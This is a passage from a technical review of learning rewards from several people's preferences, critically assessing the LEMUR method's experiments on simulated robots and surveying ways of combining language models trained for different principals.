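Hayes and colleagues warn that the algorithm's estimates of a policy's returns can be noisy or biased, so choosing the highest estimate favours policies whose returns were overestimated. They recommend running each policy again, separately and thoroughly, before choosing one.

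### Checking the reward models

Low returns can result from a poor reward model or from poor training on a good one, so researchers also test the reward models directly. In one test, they rank many individual states from the robot's runs, once by the teacher's true utility and again by the learned reward, and compute the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

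A second test ranks whole trajectories, meaning complete runs of behaviour. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. It goes through pairs of trajectories and counts the $C$ pairs that a person and the reward function put in the same order and the $D$ pairs that they put in opposite orders:

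$$\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_r)(C+D+T_h)}}$$

$T_r$ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward function, and $T_h$ counts the pairs that tie only for the person. Both tests give values from −1 to 1.

The coefficient also works on gambles between trajectories. In one of Muslimani and colleagues' examples, a reward function gives a self-driving car 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash is then worth 4, so the reward function ranks this gamble above staying parked. Most people would rank the three certain outcomes the same way but would prefer staying parked to the gamble. This reverses one of the six pairs among the four options, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Gambles are a useful test because a policy's return is an average over good and bad episodes.

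The two tests can disagree in either direction. Suppose the engineer's true scores are 1 for a gentle step, 0 for an ordinary one and −10 for a hard landing, and the reward model has learned 1, 0 and −1. The model ranks every step correctly, so the Spearman correlation is perfect. But a run with five gentle steps and one hard landing is truly worth −5, and the model scores it at 4, above the 0 it gives a run of six ordinary steps. Comparing the two runs would reveal this error. Adikari and colleagues treat the correlation over states as their main measure because, they say, comparisons determine a reward only up to a transformation that preserves order. The example counts against that argument, because the model preserves the order of the steps and still reverses the order of the runs.

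The opposite case is often harmless. A reward model may give credit for a soft landing when the arm begins to slow down rather than when the box touches the belt. This lowers the correlation over states but need not change which run scores higher. Muslimani and colleagues prove that one large family of such changes does not affect their coefficient. These changes add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any score for states. Over a long run the additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so trajectories that all start in the same state keep their order.

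Adikari and colleagues found that scores on trajectories and on states favoured different methods on MO-Hopper, a simulated hopping robot. On trajectories, FPbRL's reward models scored 0.93 and LEMUR's scored 0.86. On states, FPbRL's scored 0.65 and LEMUR's scored 0.95. The trajectories came from running each policy in the set. If six policies supplied one trajectory each, there were only 15 pairs per teacher, and reversing one pair would lower that teacher's coefficient by 0.13. The difference on trajectories is therefore weak evidence in FPbRL's favour.

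### What can be measured with people

Adikari and colleagues compute all these figures from the teachers' true utilities, which exist only because a program supplies the answers. When the teachers are people, the developers could compute hypervolume from the learned scores instead, but exploiting an error in a reward model would then raise the hypervolume. The learned scales also have an arbitrary zero, which has the same effect as an arbitrary reference point.

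The trajectory coefficient is the exception, because Muslimani and colleagues designed it to compare a reward function with a person's rankings. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues later asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune the eight weights in a lunar lander's reward function. The coefficient measured agreement with one researcher's comparisons of 148 pairs of clips. Six participants saw the coefficient as they worked, and five saw only the returns of the clips. Agents trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the second group. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, but agreement with a person's comparisons does seem to give some indication of how the trained agent will behave.

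For the packing arm, the developers could hold out 148 of the engineer's comparisons from training. If the reward model agreed with 85% of these, the coefficient would be 0.70, give or take about 0.12 from sampling alone. The engineer's own mistakes also limit the coefficient. If he mislabels one pair in twenty, even his true utility would score only about 0.90.

The developers can also test for dominance without any numbers by having the manager and the engineer watch the finished policies Q and T at work. If both prefer Q, the developers can discard T. They can count boxes packed and grippers replaced too, but these counts show what a principal gets, not how much he values it.

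Another check is to score the same behaviour with reward models that were not used in training. When Lee and colleagues did this with language models, their own method still scored higher than its rivals, while the scores of one rival that had trained well under the original reward models dropped sharply. For the arm, the developers could train a second model of the engineer's preferences on a separate batch of his answers. A policy that scores well on the first model and badly on the second has probably exploited an error in the first.

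## What do the experiments show?

Adikari and colleagues applied most of these measures to LEMUR on four simulated tasks. MO-LunarLander, MO-Hopper and MO-Cheetah come from a benchmark in *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which adapts well-known reinforcement learning tasks to have several objectives. In the fourth task, MO-MetaWorld, a robot arm closes a drawer. The main tests used two scripted teachers, and each method ran five times on each task with different random seeds.

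| Task | Reward components | Teacher A's weights | Teacher B's weights | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-LunarLander | progress to the pad, landing, main-engine fuel, side-engine fuel | 0.6, 0.05, 0.3, 0.05 | 0.6, 0.05, 0.05, 0.3 | 100,000 |
| MO-Hopper | speed, height, effort | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 750,000 |
| MO-Cheetah | speed, effort | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 750,000 |
| MO-MetaWorld | progress on the drawer, effort | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 500,000 |

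The lunar lander weights do not match the paper's description of its teachers. Adikari and colleagues write that teacher A rewards precise, stable landings and teacher B rewards saving fuel. But both teachers put most of their weight on reaching the pad, and they differ only in which engine's fuel they reward saving.

Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR against five baselines. The naive baseline pools everyone's labels into one reward model, and the utilitarian baseline averages the rewards it learns from each teacher. The other three are MORAL, Pb-MORL and FPbRL, which they adapted to the new tasks. They also trained the oracle for comparison. All five baselines started from the same exploration data as LEMUR, and all except MORAL received the same number of comparisons.

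### Results on the four tasks

The main charts show each teacher's return as training proceeds. LEMUR comes closest to the oracle for both teachers on every task. The naive and utilitarian baselines hardly improve. MORAL makes early progress on MO-LunarLander and MO-Hopper, but its returns on MO-Hopper start to decline halfway through training. Pb-MORL does better than the naive and utilitarian baselines but worse than LEMUR.

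These charts use each teacher's best return from any of the six policies, so two policies that each specialize in one teacher could score as well as a single policy that is a good compromise. The advantage over Pb-MORL is smaller on hypervolume and sparsity, which describe the whole set of policies. The table gives means and standard deviations over the five runs.

| Task | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, Pb-MORL | Sparsity, LEMUR | Sparsity, Pb-MORL |
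|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-LunarLander | 11,000 ± 350 | 10,900 ± 570 | 3.1 ± 2.7 | 4.1 ± 1.4 |
| MO-Hopper | 3.67 ± 0.28 million | 2.27 ± 0.03 million | 250 ± 6 | 1,068 ± 355 |
| MO-Cheetah | 48.6 ± 1.3 million | 49.0 ± 1.2 million | 3,002 ± 1,581 | 4,129 ± 2,826 |
| MO-MetaWorld | 2.40 ± 0.97 million | 3.03 ± 2.25 million | 429 ± 423 | 3,814 ± 3,619 |

LEMUR is clearly ahead of Pb-MORL only on MO-Hopper, where its hypervolume is 62% higher. On the other three tasks, the differences in hypervolume are smaller than the variation between runs, and Pb-MORL has the higher average on two of them. LEMUR's average sparsity is lower on all four tasks, but again the difference is clear only on MO-Hopper.

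Hypervolume is a poor guide to performance on MO-MetaWorld. FPbRL has a higher hypervolume than LEMUR there, at 2.90 million, but does not succeed at closing the drawer. Success rate is the more relevant measure for this task, and LEMUR's is the closest to the oracle's. The hypervolume figures also contain at least one misprint. FPbRL's standard deviation on MO-Hopper is over 60 times its mean, which is impossible for five non-negative numbers.

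The reward models' accuracy varies similarly. The next table gives the Spearman correlation over single states and then the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient over whole runs.

| Task | LEMUR | Pb-MORL | FPbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Hopper | 0.95, 0.86 | 0.51, 0.34 | 0.65, 0.93 |
| MO-Cheetah | 0.71, 0.90 | 0.70, 0.90 | 0.51, 0.63 |
| MO-MetaWorld | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.23, 0.30 | 0.09, 0.17 |

LEMUR's reward models are much better than Pb-MORL's on MO-Hopper, which probably explains its lead there. On MO-Cheetah the two methods learn equally accurate rewards. On MO-MetaWorld LEMUR has the best scores, but a coefficient of 0.35 means it still puts about a third of the pairs of runs in the wrong order. Adikari and colleagues say that LEMUR's advantage is largest on MO-Hopper and MO-MetaWorld because the teachers' profiles conflict most there, but the profiles are the same on MO-MetaWorld and MO-Cheetah,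 so they cannot alone explain why the advantage is larger on MO-MetaWorld.

### Why the baselines did badly

From the flat curves of the naive and utilitarian baselines, Adikari and colleagues conclude that combining conflicting rewards into one number harms performance. The utilitarian baseline is weak evidence for this. If $v$ is the total reward for speed on MO-Cheetah and $c$ the total for effort, which is negative, the average of the two teachers' utilities is

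$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6v + 0.4c) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4v + 0.6c) = 0.5v + 0.5c.$$

This is a sensible reward for a running robot. Any policy that maximises it is Pareto-optimal for the two teachers, so combining the rewards cannot by itself give both of them low returns. When both returns stay low, the agent has failed to learn the task.

Two variants of LEMUR, one with random weights and one with a Gini rule, did about as well as the usual version on MO-Cheetah, even though neither gave each policy a lasting trade-off of its own. This also suggests that averaging was not the problem.

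Unlike these variants, the utilitarian agent has only one policy, so it cannot learn from the experience of other policies. Adikari and colleagues also run it with the same settings as the population of six, which may suit a single policy badly. The naive baseline has the same limitations, so its failure does not show how much harm pooled labels do. A fairer test would train six policies on the averaged reward with a shared buffer and compare them with LEMUR's usual six.

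FPbRL is handicapped on the three robot tasks because it trains with PPO, which also slowed LEMUR down on MO-Cheetah. Adikari and colleagues kept PPO because FPbRL's method of fair policy improvement was designed for that kind of algorithm, but this means the comparison cannot be used to judge the welfare functions. *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, 2026) reports that FPbRL learned efficient and fair policies in other environments, even from synthetic teachers that made mistakes.

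MORAL received more help than the other methods. Its artificial experts trained for a million steps on the true utilities and supplied 50 episodes of demonstrations. It was also allowed up to 5,000 queries about the weights. Adikari and colleagues replaced its original algorithm with soft actor-critic, which improved its returns. But the rewards it learned depended only on the robot's state, while the penalty for effort depends on the action. The two teachers on MO-Cheetah differ only in how they weigh speed against effort, so MORAL could detect the difference only indirectly, from the experts' postures and speeds. The weights it learned also collapsed during training on MO-Cheetah, which Adikari and colleagues attribute to how it learns them.

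Pb-MORL is the most informative baseline because, on the robot tasks, it trains six policies with the same algorithm as LEMUR and differs mainly in how it learns rewards. Adikari and colleagues describe two ways of extending it to several teachers, either pooling the labels or training separate models and averaging them, but they report only one set of results. Publishing both would help show whether pooling limits Pb-MORL's performance on MO-Hopper.

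### What it means to match the oracle

Pb-MORL did well in its developers' tests, which used one scripted teacher and tasks with a small number of possible actions. Mu and colleagues tried it on three standard problems: a submarine that looks for treasure, a tree whose fruits differ in six nutrients, and a grid where an agent gathers gold and gems while avoiding enemies. Its expected utility was close to the oracle's on all three, although its hypervolume was lower than the oracle's on the grid problem. Pb-MORL had higher expected utility than the oracle on an energy-storage task, and it did better than the oracle on both measures on a motorway-driving task.

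Unstable training may explain why an agent could do better with learned rewards than with the true ones. On the motorway, the performance of the oracle, which trained on the true reward, fell sharply after early gains and then recovered slowly. The learned reward may have been easier to train on, even though it contained less information. This explanation is simpler than the one Mu and colleagues suggest, which is that preferences guide an agent more flexibly through a complicated task. Their scripted teacher computes every answer from the true reward, so the answers contain no information that the reward lacks.

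LEMUR also slightly exceeded its oracle on MO-Cheetah with the standard profiles, so the oracle is a reference point rather than an upper limit. Results close to the oracle's show that learning the rewards from comparisons reduced performance only a little. Both agents could still have found poor compromises, since the oracle has the same six policies and the same limited training time.

### How much do the teachers disagree?

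To test how well a method handles conflict, the teachers need to want different behaviour. Adikari and colleagues report some figures for another purpose that make it possible to check this on MO-Cheetah. They made new policies by averaging the parameters of two trained networks and measured each policy's return to both teachers. One of these policies earned 2,332.0 for teacher A and 1,485.3 for teacher B, which gives two equations for the speed and effort rewards:

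$$0.6v + 0.4c = 2332.0, \qquad 0.4v + 0.6c = 1485.3$$

The solution is about 4,025 for speed and −208 for effort, so the effort penalty is only 5% of the speed reward. Teacher B is supposed to prefer slow, energy-efficient gaits, but its reward for this robot includes 1,610 points for speed and a penalty of only 125 for effort. For the other four policies in the same set, the effort penalty is between 5% and 10% of the speed reward.

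With a weight of 0.4 on speed and 0.6 on effort, B accepts up to 0.67 points of extra effort for each additional point of speed. A accepts up to 1.5, so the teachers disagree about a faster gait only when the extra effort falls between those two limits. In the example, the robot uses an average of about 0.05 points of effort per point of speed, so both teachers would probably like it to run faster. They could disagree near the robot's limit, where the effort needed for extra speed may rise steeply, but they want much the same thing for most of training.

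On MO-Cheetah, the best run from LEMUR's set had an average Gini welfare score of 4,886 (standard deviation 412), compared with 3,313 (standard deviation 929) for Pb-MORL. The gap is about 3.5 times its standard error. These scores are better evidence of compromise than the main charts because both teachers' returns come from the same run of a single policy.

But whenever the robot runs forward, A's return is higher than B's, since the difference between them is $0.2(v-c)$ and $c$ is never positive. The Gini rule then always gives B's return a weight of 2/3, and the score becomes

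$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.6v + 0.4c) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.4v + 0.6c) \approx 0.47v + 0.53c.$$

This is another fixed reward for speed and effort, similar to the one the utilitarian baseline failed to learn. LEMUR probably scored higher mainly because its robot ran faster, which both teachers favored. The result shows that a LEMUR policy can serve both teachers well on a task where they mostly want the same thing.

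The welfare gap on MO-Cheetah is also hard to reconcile with the other results for that task, where LEMUR and Pb-MORL have nearly the same hypervolume and equally accurate reward models. The paper's main text lists MO-Cheetah among the tasks where Pb-MORL most visibly trails LEMUR, but an appendix says the two methods' returns are closest there.

### Tests with stronger conflict

Adikari and colleagues also moved the teachers' profiles further apart. The table shows how much extra effort each teacher on MO-Cheetah would accept for one more point of speed, and what the example policy would be worth to teacher B.

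| Level of conflict | Weights of A; B | Extra effort A accepts | Extra effort B accepts | Example policy's return to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.6, 0.4; 0.4, 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1,485 |
| Hard | 0.75, 0.25; 0.25, 0.75 | 3 | 0.33 | 850 |
| Harder | 0.9, 0.1; 0.1, 0.9 | 9 | 0.11 | 215 |

At the hardest level, B accepts only about twice the average cost in the example, so the two teachers probably disagree about many faster gaits. B still prefers the example run to standing still, which would earn nothing. LEMUR kept over 0.9 of the oracle's normalised return for both teachers at every level.

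On MO-Hopper, Adikari and colleagues kept teacher A's profile fixed and raised teacher B's weight on height from 0.5 to 0.8. LEMUR reached 81–87% of the oracle's return with the standard profiles and 86–97% with the harder ones. They also tested LEMUR on MO-Cheetah with teachers who almost agreed, and it learned slightly more slowly but ended close to the oracle.

These tests are good evidence that LEMUR can still learn accurate rewards when scripted teachers differ strongly. They are weaker evidence about compromise because they again take each teacher's best return separately, a limitation that matters more as the teachers' disagreement grows.

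The tests with stronger conflict included none of the five baselines, so it is unknown whether LEMUR's advantage grows as teachers disagree more, as it should if the argument for separate reward models is right. LEMUR's clear lead on MO-Hopper, where the main profiles differ most, is consistent with that argument. However, MO-Hopper also has three reward components while MO-Cheetah has two, which could explain the lead instead. A more direct test would be to run LEMUR and Pb-MORL on the hardest profiles and plot both teachers' returns from each policy.

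### Mistakes, fewer questions and more teachers

People make mistakes when they compare clips, so Adikari and colleagues reversed some of the scripted answers at random. On MO-Cheetah, LEMUR's returns held up reasonably well with up to 15% of the answers reversed, while Pb-MORL's got worse.

Random mistakes are fairly easy to correct with enough data. If a teacher always prefers one clip to another and 15% of the answers are reversed, 85% still favour the right clip, so the reward model can learn the correct order. Consistent mistakes, such as those caused by an engineer's false belief about what causes wear, are harder to correct, because more answers only make the reward model more confident in them. The noise tests on LEMUR do not cover consistent mistakes. Siddique's tests of FPbRL come closer, because they included short-sighted synthetic teachers.

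Adikari and colleagues varied the number of questions per teacher on MO-Cheetah from 260 to 5,200, with 3,900 as the default. More questions gave faster learning and higher returns, but 260 were enough to produce adequate policies for both teachers. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would need about 13 to 22 minutes to answer 260 questions and 4 to 7 hours to answer 5,200.

The low figure is encouraging, but it may depend on the task. Both teachers on MO-Cheetah reward forward motion, which is easy to recognise in a clip of 50 steps. If wear on a packing arm's gripper showed only in small differences of force, the engineer would probably have to make more comparisons, and perhaps use instruments to detect those differences.

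Adikari and colleagues also trained LEMUR with three and four teachers on MO-Cheetah, and its returns stayed close to the oracle's for every teacher. Each added teacher requires another reward model but no other changes to the method. This is evidence that several reward models can be trained together.

The MO-Cheetah experiment is weaker evidence that LEMUR can handle more complicated disagreements. MO-Cheetah has only two reward components, so a teacher's profile is a single number, the weight on speed. A third teacher who gave speed and effort equal weight would have a utility exactly halfway between those of A and B, so any policy that gave A and B high returns would give the third teacher a high return too. But at the warehouse, a safety officer who wanted the arm to keep away from people would add a concern that neither the manager nor the engineer has. A test with four teachers on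 MO-LunarLander, which has four reward components, could include disagreements of that kind.

### A trial with human teachers

In a small trial on MO-Cheetah, the researchers themselves acted as the teachers. Teacher A had a short written instruction to prefer fast forward motion, and teacher B had one to prefer calm, low-effort motion. They watched each pair of clips looping side by side in a browser.

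Each teacher answered 200 questions over eight sessions, in less than half an hour altogether. Both saw the same pairs of clips, and teacher A finished each session before teacher B began. After every session LEMUR updated its reward models and trained its policies for another 60,000 steps. For comparison, Adikari and colleagues trained one agent on A's answers alone and another on B's.

The agent trained for A ran with long, bounding strides, while the one trained for B moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. LEMUR learned a set of policies from both teachers' answers, including one that Adikari and colleagues describe as balancing the teachers' preferences.

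The trial shows that a few hundred human answers can produce visibly different behaviour for different goals. It also involves a conflict that the main experiment largely lacks, because the human teacher B's answers led to a slower robot, whereas the scripted teacher B usually gains when the robot goes faster. This makes the trial closer to the problem of the manager and the engineer.

For the human-trained policies, Adikari and colleagues show only pictures of the robots' movements, with no scores and no comparison with Pb-MORL or the other rival methods. They judged LEMUR's policy to be balanced themselves, having designed the method and knowing what it was supposed to do. Even without a formula for the teachers' true utilities, they could have held back some of the answers to test the reward models, or asked each teacher to choose between finished policies without saying which agent had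 produced them.

The disagreement was also assigned in advance. Each teacher had one clear aim that fitted into a short instruction, and knew how the agent would use the answers. A real maintenance engineer might care about several kinds of wear, judge them inconsistently, or change his mind after seeing the arm at work. Adikari and colleagues present the trial as a feasibility test and call for a larger study with independent participants.

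### Has anyone repeated the results?

No independent replication of LEMUR seems to have appeared by early October 2026, a little over two months after the paper. Drago and colleagues cite it among methods that simplify the problem by collecting feedback separately for each objective, but they illustrate their own theory with a small grid world and do not compare the two approaches. Adikari and colleagues report that training takes about three to five hours with one GPU and 12 processors, so replication would take fairly little compute.

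## How is this done with language models?

The manager and the engineer could have the same disagreement about a chatbot that tells operators how to run the packing arm. The chatbot's language model is the policy, and each principal's reward model scores its replies. Unlike the policy for a robot such as MO-Cheetah, a language model can write sensible replies before it trains on either principal's feedback, and its developers want to keep that ability. It also costs far more to train than a small control network, so few developers would train a separate model for each of six choices of weights. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to set the trade-off after training. In most of their work, each reward model represents an attribute, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Only a few studies have learned rewards that represent people.

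### Staying close to a reference model

Training starts from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which has usually learned to follow instructions already. If training pursued a learned reward without limit, the model could drift into strange text that exploits the reward model's errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For principal $i$, they maximise

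$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R_i(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a whole reply, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

The best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi_i(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_i(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(R_i(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z_i(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the formula for $R_i$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

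$$\beta \log Z_i(x) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is at most zero, with equality only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_i$. Ideal training therefore multiplies each reply's probability by the exponential of its reward and rescales the results to sum to one.

### Multiplying the principals' policies

Suppose that the developers want the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights that add up to 1. The same formula gives

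$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}} \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i R_i/\beta\Big) = \prod_i \Big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(R_i/\beta)\Big)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i^{\,w_i}.$$

The middle step splits $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ into the factors $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{w_i}$, which multiply back to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ because the weights add up to 1. The best policy for the weighted sum is therefore the weighted product of the best policies for each reward alone, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. This requires every policy to have the same reference model and $\beta$.

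The developers can train one model for the manager and one for the engineer, then compute the best compromise for any weights without retraining. Suppose an operator asks how fast to run the arm, and only three replies are possible.

| Reply | Manager's model | Engineer's model | Product, equal weights | Product, 0.8 for manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 70% | 2% | 23% | 52% |
| Full speed for urgent orders only | 28% | 28% | 54% | 42% |
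| Slow | 2% | 70% | 23% | 6% |

Averaging the two models' probabilities would leave the middle reply at 28%. The product raises it to 54% because each of the other replies is very unlikely under one of the models. The chatbot's probabilities change gradually with the weights, whereas the packing arm jumps from S to Q to P. The penalty makes the change gradual, so with a very small $\beta$ the chatbot would jump too.

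Multiplying policies avoids some of the problems with learned scales. Adding a constant to all the engineer's scores changes only $Z_i$. But doubling his scores doubles the exponent in his model, which gives him more influence at the same policy weight. Multiplying policies therefore still leaves open how to compare one principal's scores with another's.

### Choosing one token at a time

A real model can write too many replies to list, so nobody can compute the rescaling factor for the product. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the product to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the method runs every model on the text so far and picks the token with the highest weighted product of probabilities. This is equivalent to picking the token with the highest sum of the models' logits (the raw scores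 behind the probabilities), each multiplied by its policy weight.

The token-by-token shortcut ignores what comes later in the reply. Suppose that both models begin with "Run" 60% of the time and with "Check" 40% of the time. After "Run", the manager's model continues with "fast" and the engineer's with "slowly", each with probability 0.99. After "Check", both continue in the same way. Only 23% of replies begin with "Run" under the exact product with equal weights, because every continuation of "Run" is very unlikely under one of the models. The shortcut picks "Run" because it uses only the probabilities of the first word, on which the models agree. Shi and colleagues expect little loss from such greedy choices. This is plausible when the models differ in tone, but less so when they recommend opposite actions.

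In one study, researchers used rewards for different attributes of a text, rather than for different principals' preferences. They trained one version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, for the quality of summaries and another for their faithfulness, then mixed the models' outputs using eleven settings of the weights. This generally gave better trade-offs than training a separate model on each weighted sum of the rewards. For a chatbot, however, separate training balanced harmlessness and humour better. With three equally weighted objectives, mixing outputs earned 12.8% more reward than averaging the models' parameters, which takes less computation.

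Mixing outputs works even if the models differ in size, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. But every model must run for every token, so a chatbot for ten principals needs about ten times the computation.

### Averaging the parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, avoid that cost by averaging the models themselves. They fine-tune one copy of a pretrained model on each reward and then combine the parameters $\theta_i$ of the copies:

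$$\theta_\lambda = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \theta_i \quad \text{with } \lambda_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than any of the networks combined to make it. A user can try different values of $\lambda$ on sample prompts and keep the best.

It is not obvious that averaging the weights should work. Suppose two tiny networks, each with two hidden units, return any positive number $x$ unchanged. In the first network, the incoming and outgoing weights are 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second. In the second network, they are the reverse. Averaging the networks makes all four weights ½, so each unit contributes $x/4$ and the output is $x/2$ instead of $x$.

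Fine-tuning from one start avoids this because the copies stay close together. If copy $i$ differs from the start $\theta_0$ by a small change $\delta_i$, and $f$ stands for the logits, then

$$f\Big(\theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i \delta_i\Big) \approx f(\theta_0) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \nabla f(\theta_0)\, \delta_i \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, f(\theta_i).$$

Averaging the parameters then has nearly the same effect as averaging the logits, as multi-objective decoding does. Rame and colleagues state this idea as a testable condition, that on every reward the averaged model should score at least as high as the same average of the separate models' scores. They prove that the condition approximately holds in a simplified case with quadratic rewards, and warn that it fails for networks trained from scratch.

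They tested the condition on LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, using two reward models for news summaries, one for completeness and one for factual accuracy. Averaging the models from two training runs gave a front much like the one from many runs on weighted sums of the rewards. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. The averaged models scored 0.367 and the models trained on weighted sums scored 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, the averaged models did slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186. The diversity of human opinion was part of their motivation, but the rewards for summaries represent attributes of the text, not different people's opinions. In several other tasks, all the reward models measure whether an answer is adequate and differ only in how their developers built them, so they represent neither distinct attributes nor distinct people.

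Averaging models can work poorly even when they were trained from the same starting model. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) averaged the parameters of two copies of Llama 3.1 8B that they had trained separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Another language model scored the separate models 3.57 and 5.79 for helpfulness and the averaged model 4.03, below their midpoint of 4.68. For harmlessness, the separate models scored 8.71 and 8.47 and the averaged model 8.33, lower than both. Shi and colleagues also show that, with the usual penalty, the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards need not be any average of the separate models' parameters.

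### The same test on a robot

Adikari and colleagues tried parameter averaging on MO-Cheetah. They trained two policies from the same initial network, one on each scripted teacher's learned rewards, and averaged the policies' parameters using five different weightings. In the table, $\lambda$ is the weight on the policy trained for teacher B.

| $\lambda$ | Return to teacher A | Return to teacher B |
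|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,332 | 1,485 |
| 0.4 | 1,029 | 636 |
| 0.5 | 820 | 498 |
| 0.6 | 896 | 546 |
| 0.8 | 2,428 | 1,548 |

The midpoint is worse for both teachers than any other setting in the table. The teachers' profiles imply that it earns about 1,460 points for speed, compared with 4,025 at $\lambda = 0.2$. This drop is probably because the two networks learned to run in different ways, and their average does not run well in either way. Conflict between the teachers cannot explain it, since both usually gain when the robot runs faster.

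The highest Gini welfare score in the table is about 1,840, at $\lambda = 0.8$, far below LEMUR's 4,886. The comparison is rough because LEMUR's figure comes from its best runs and the table gives averages. The table also omits scores for the two unmixed policies, so it doesn't show how much mixing them lowered the score.

Adikari and colleagues conclude that averaging depends on fine-tuned models staying in a connected region of parameter space. Their result fits Rame and colleagues' warning about training from scratch and does not contradict the findings on language models. A shared but untrained network gives both policies the same starting point, but not a common way to run. Rame and colleagues report success on a locomotion task when the copies started from a pretrained policy. For LEMUR, a closer test would first train a robot to run well and then fine-tune a copy of its policy for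 each teacher.

### Writing the weights into the prompt

A single model can also learn to follow weights given in its prompt. Lee and colleagues put them at the start, for example asking for a reply that is 80% harmless and 20% helpful, and reward the reply with the matching weighted sum of the rewards. If the training weights are drawn from a fixed distribution, the model can get too little training on the hard ones. Concentrating on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but gave poor trade-offs between humour and helpfulness. They therefore keep shifting the distribution towards the weights at which the current model does worst.

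Their model took 8.95 GPU hours to train, about a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each choice of weights. By their measurements, it had the best Pareto front on most tasks. The rewards again represented attributes rather than principals. When each reward represents a principal, the methods also differ in what happens when a new principal joins.

| Method | Models to train | Models that run for each token | If another principal joins |
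|---|---|---|---|
| Training on weighted sums | one for each choice of weights | one | train the whole set again |
| Averaging parameters | one for each reward | one | train one more from the same start |
| Mixing outputs | one for each reward | all of them | train one more with the same tokens |
| Weights in the prompt | one | one | train the model again |

### Rewards that stand for people

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) learned rewards that represent individuals. Participants wrote their opinions on thousands of moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A 70-billion-parameter language model used a group's opinions to generate statements that the group might agree on. The participants then rated each statement for agreement and quality.

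The researchers used the ratings both to fine-tune the language model to write better candidate statements and to train a reward model that predicts how much a given person would agree with a given statement. For a new question, the system writes several candidates, predicts every member's rating of each one, and uses a welfare function to combine the predicted ratings.

Participants preferred the resulting statements more than 70% of the time over those from a language model that was only prompted, and more than 65% of the time over the best opinion written by a person. The full system also did significantly better than a fine-tuned version without the ranking step, so predicting each person's reaction improved the results beyond what fine-tuning achieved. In another test, the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, and those members were more likely to disagree with the statement.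 This is good evidence that the system used what individuals had written rather than producing bland text that anyone would accept.

LEMUR needs hundreds of answers to train each teacher's network. Bakker and colleagues instead train one network that reads a person's opinion along with the candidate, so a new person only has to write a paragraph. But two people who write the same paragraph get the same predicted rating, even if their reasons differ, and someone who writes badly may get a poor prediction. The engineer could correct a network trained on his own answers by giving more of them, but it is harder to see how he would correct a general model's guess about people who write as he does.

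Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues developed this approach further in a study of 5,734 participants, published in *Science* in 2024. Their system also writes candidate statements from a group's opinions, but it predicts how each member would rank them and combines the rankings with a voting rule. This avoids comparing the strength of one person's agreement with another's. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to revise it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups were less divided after the process, and the researchers repeated the main findings in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

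Both studies measure agreement with a text. A group may agree on a paragraph about taxes and still disagree about the rate, and the manager and the engineer could endorse a statement about balancing speed with care without deciding how fast the arm should move. The studies do establish that predicting individual reactions can improve a collective choice among real people, which the experiments with scripted teachers could not show.

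### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, learns a reward model for each group of annotators, inferring the groups if nobody recorded them. It then trains one language model to maximise

$$\min_k \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

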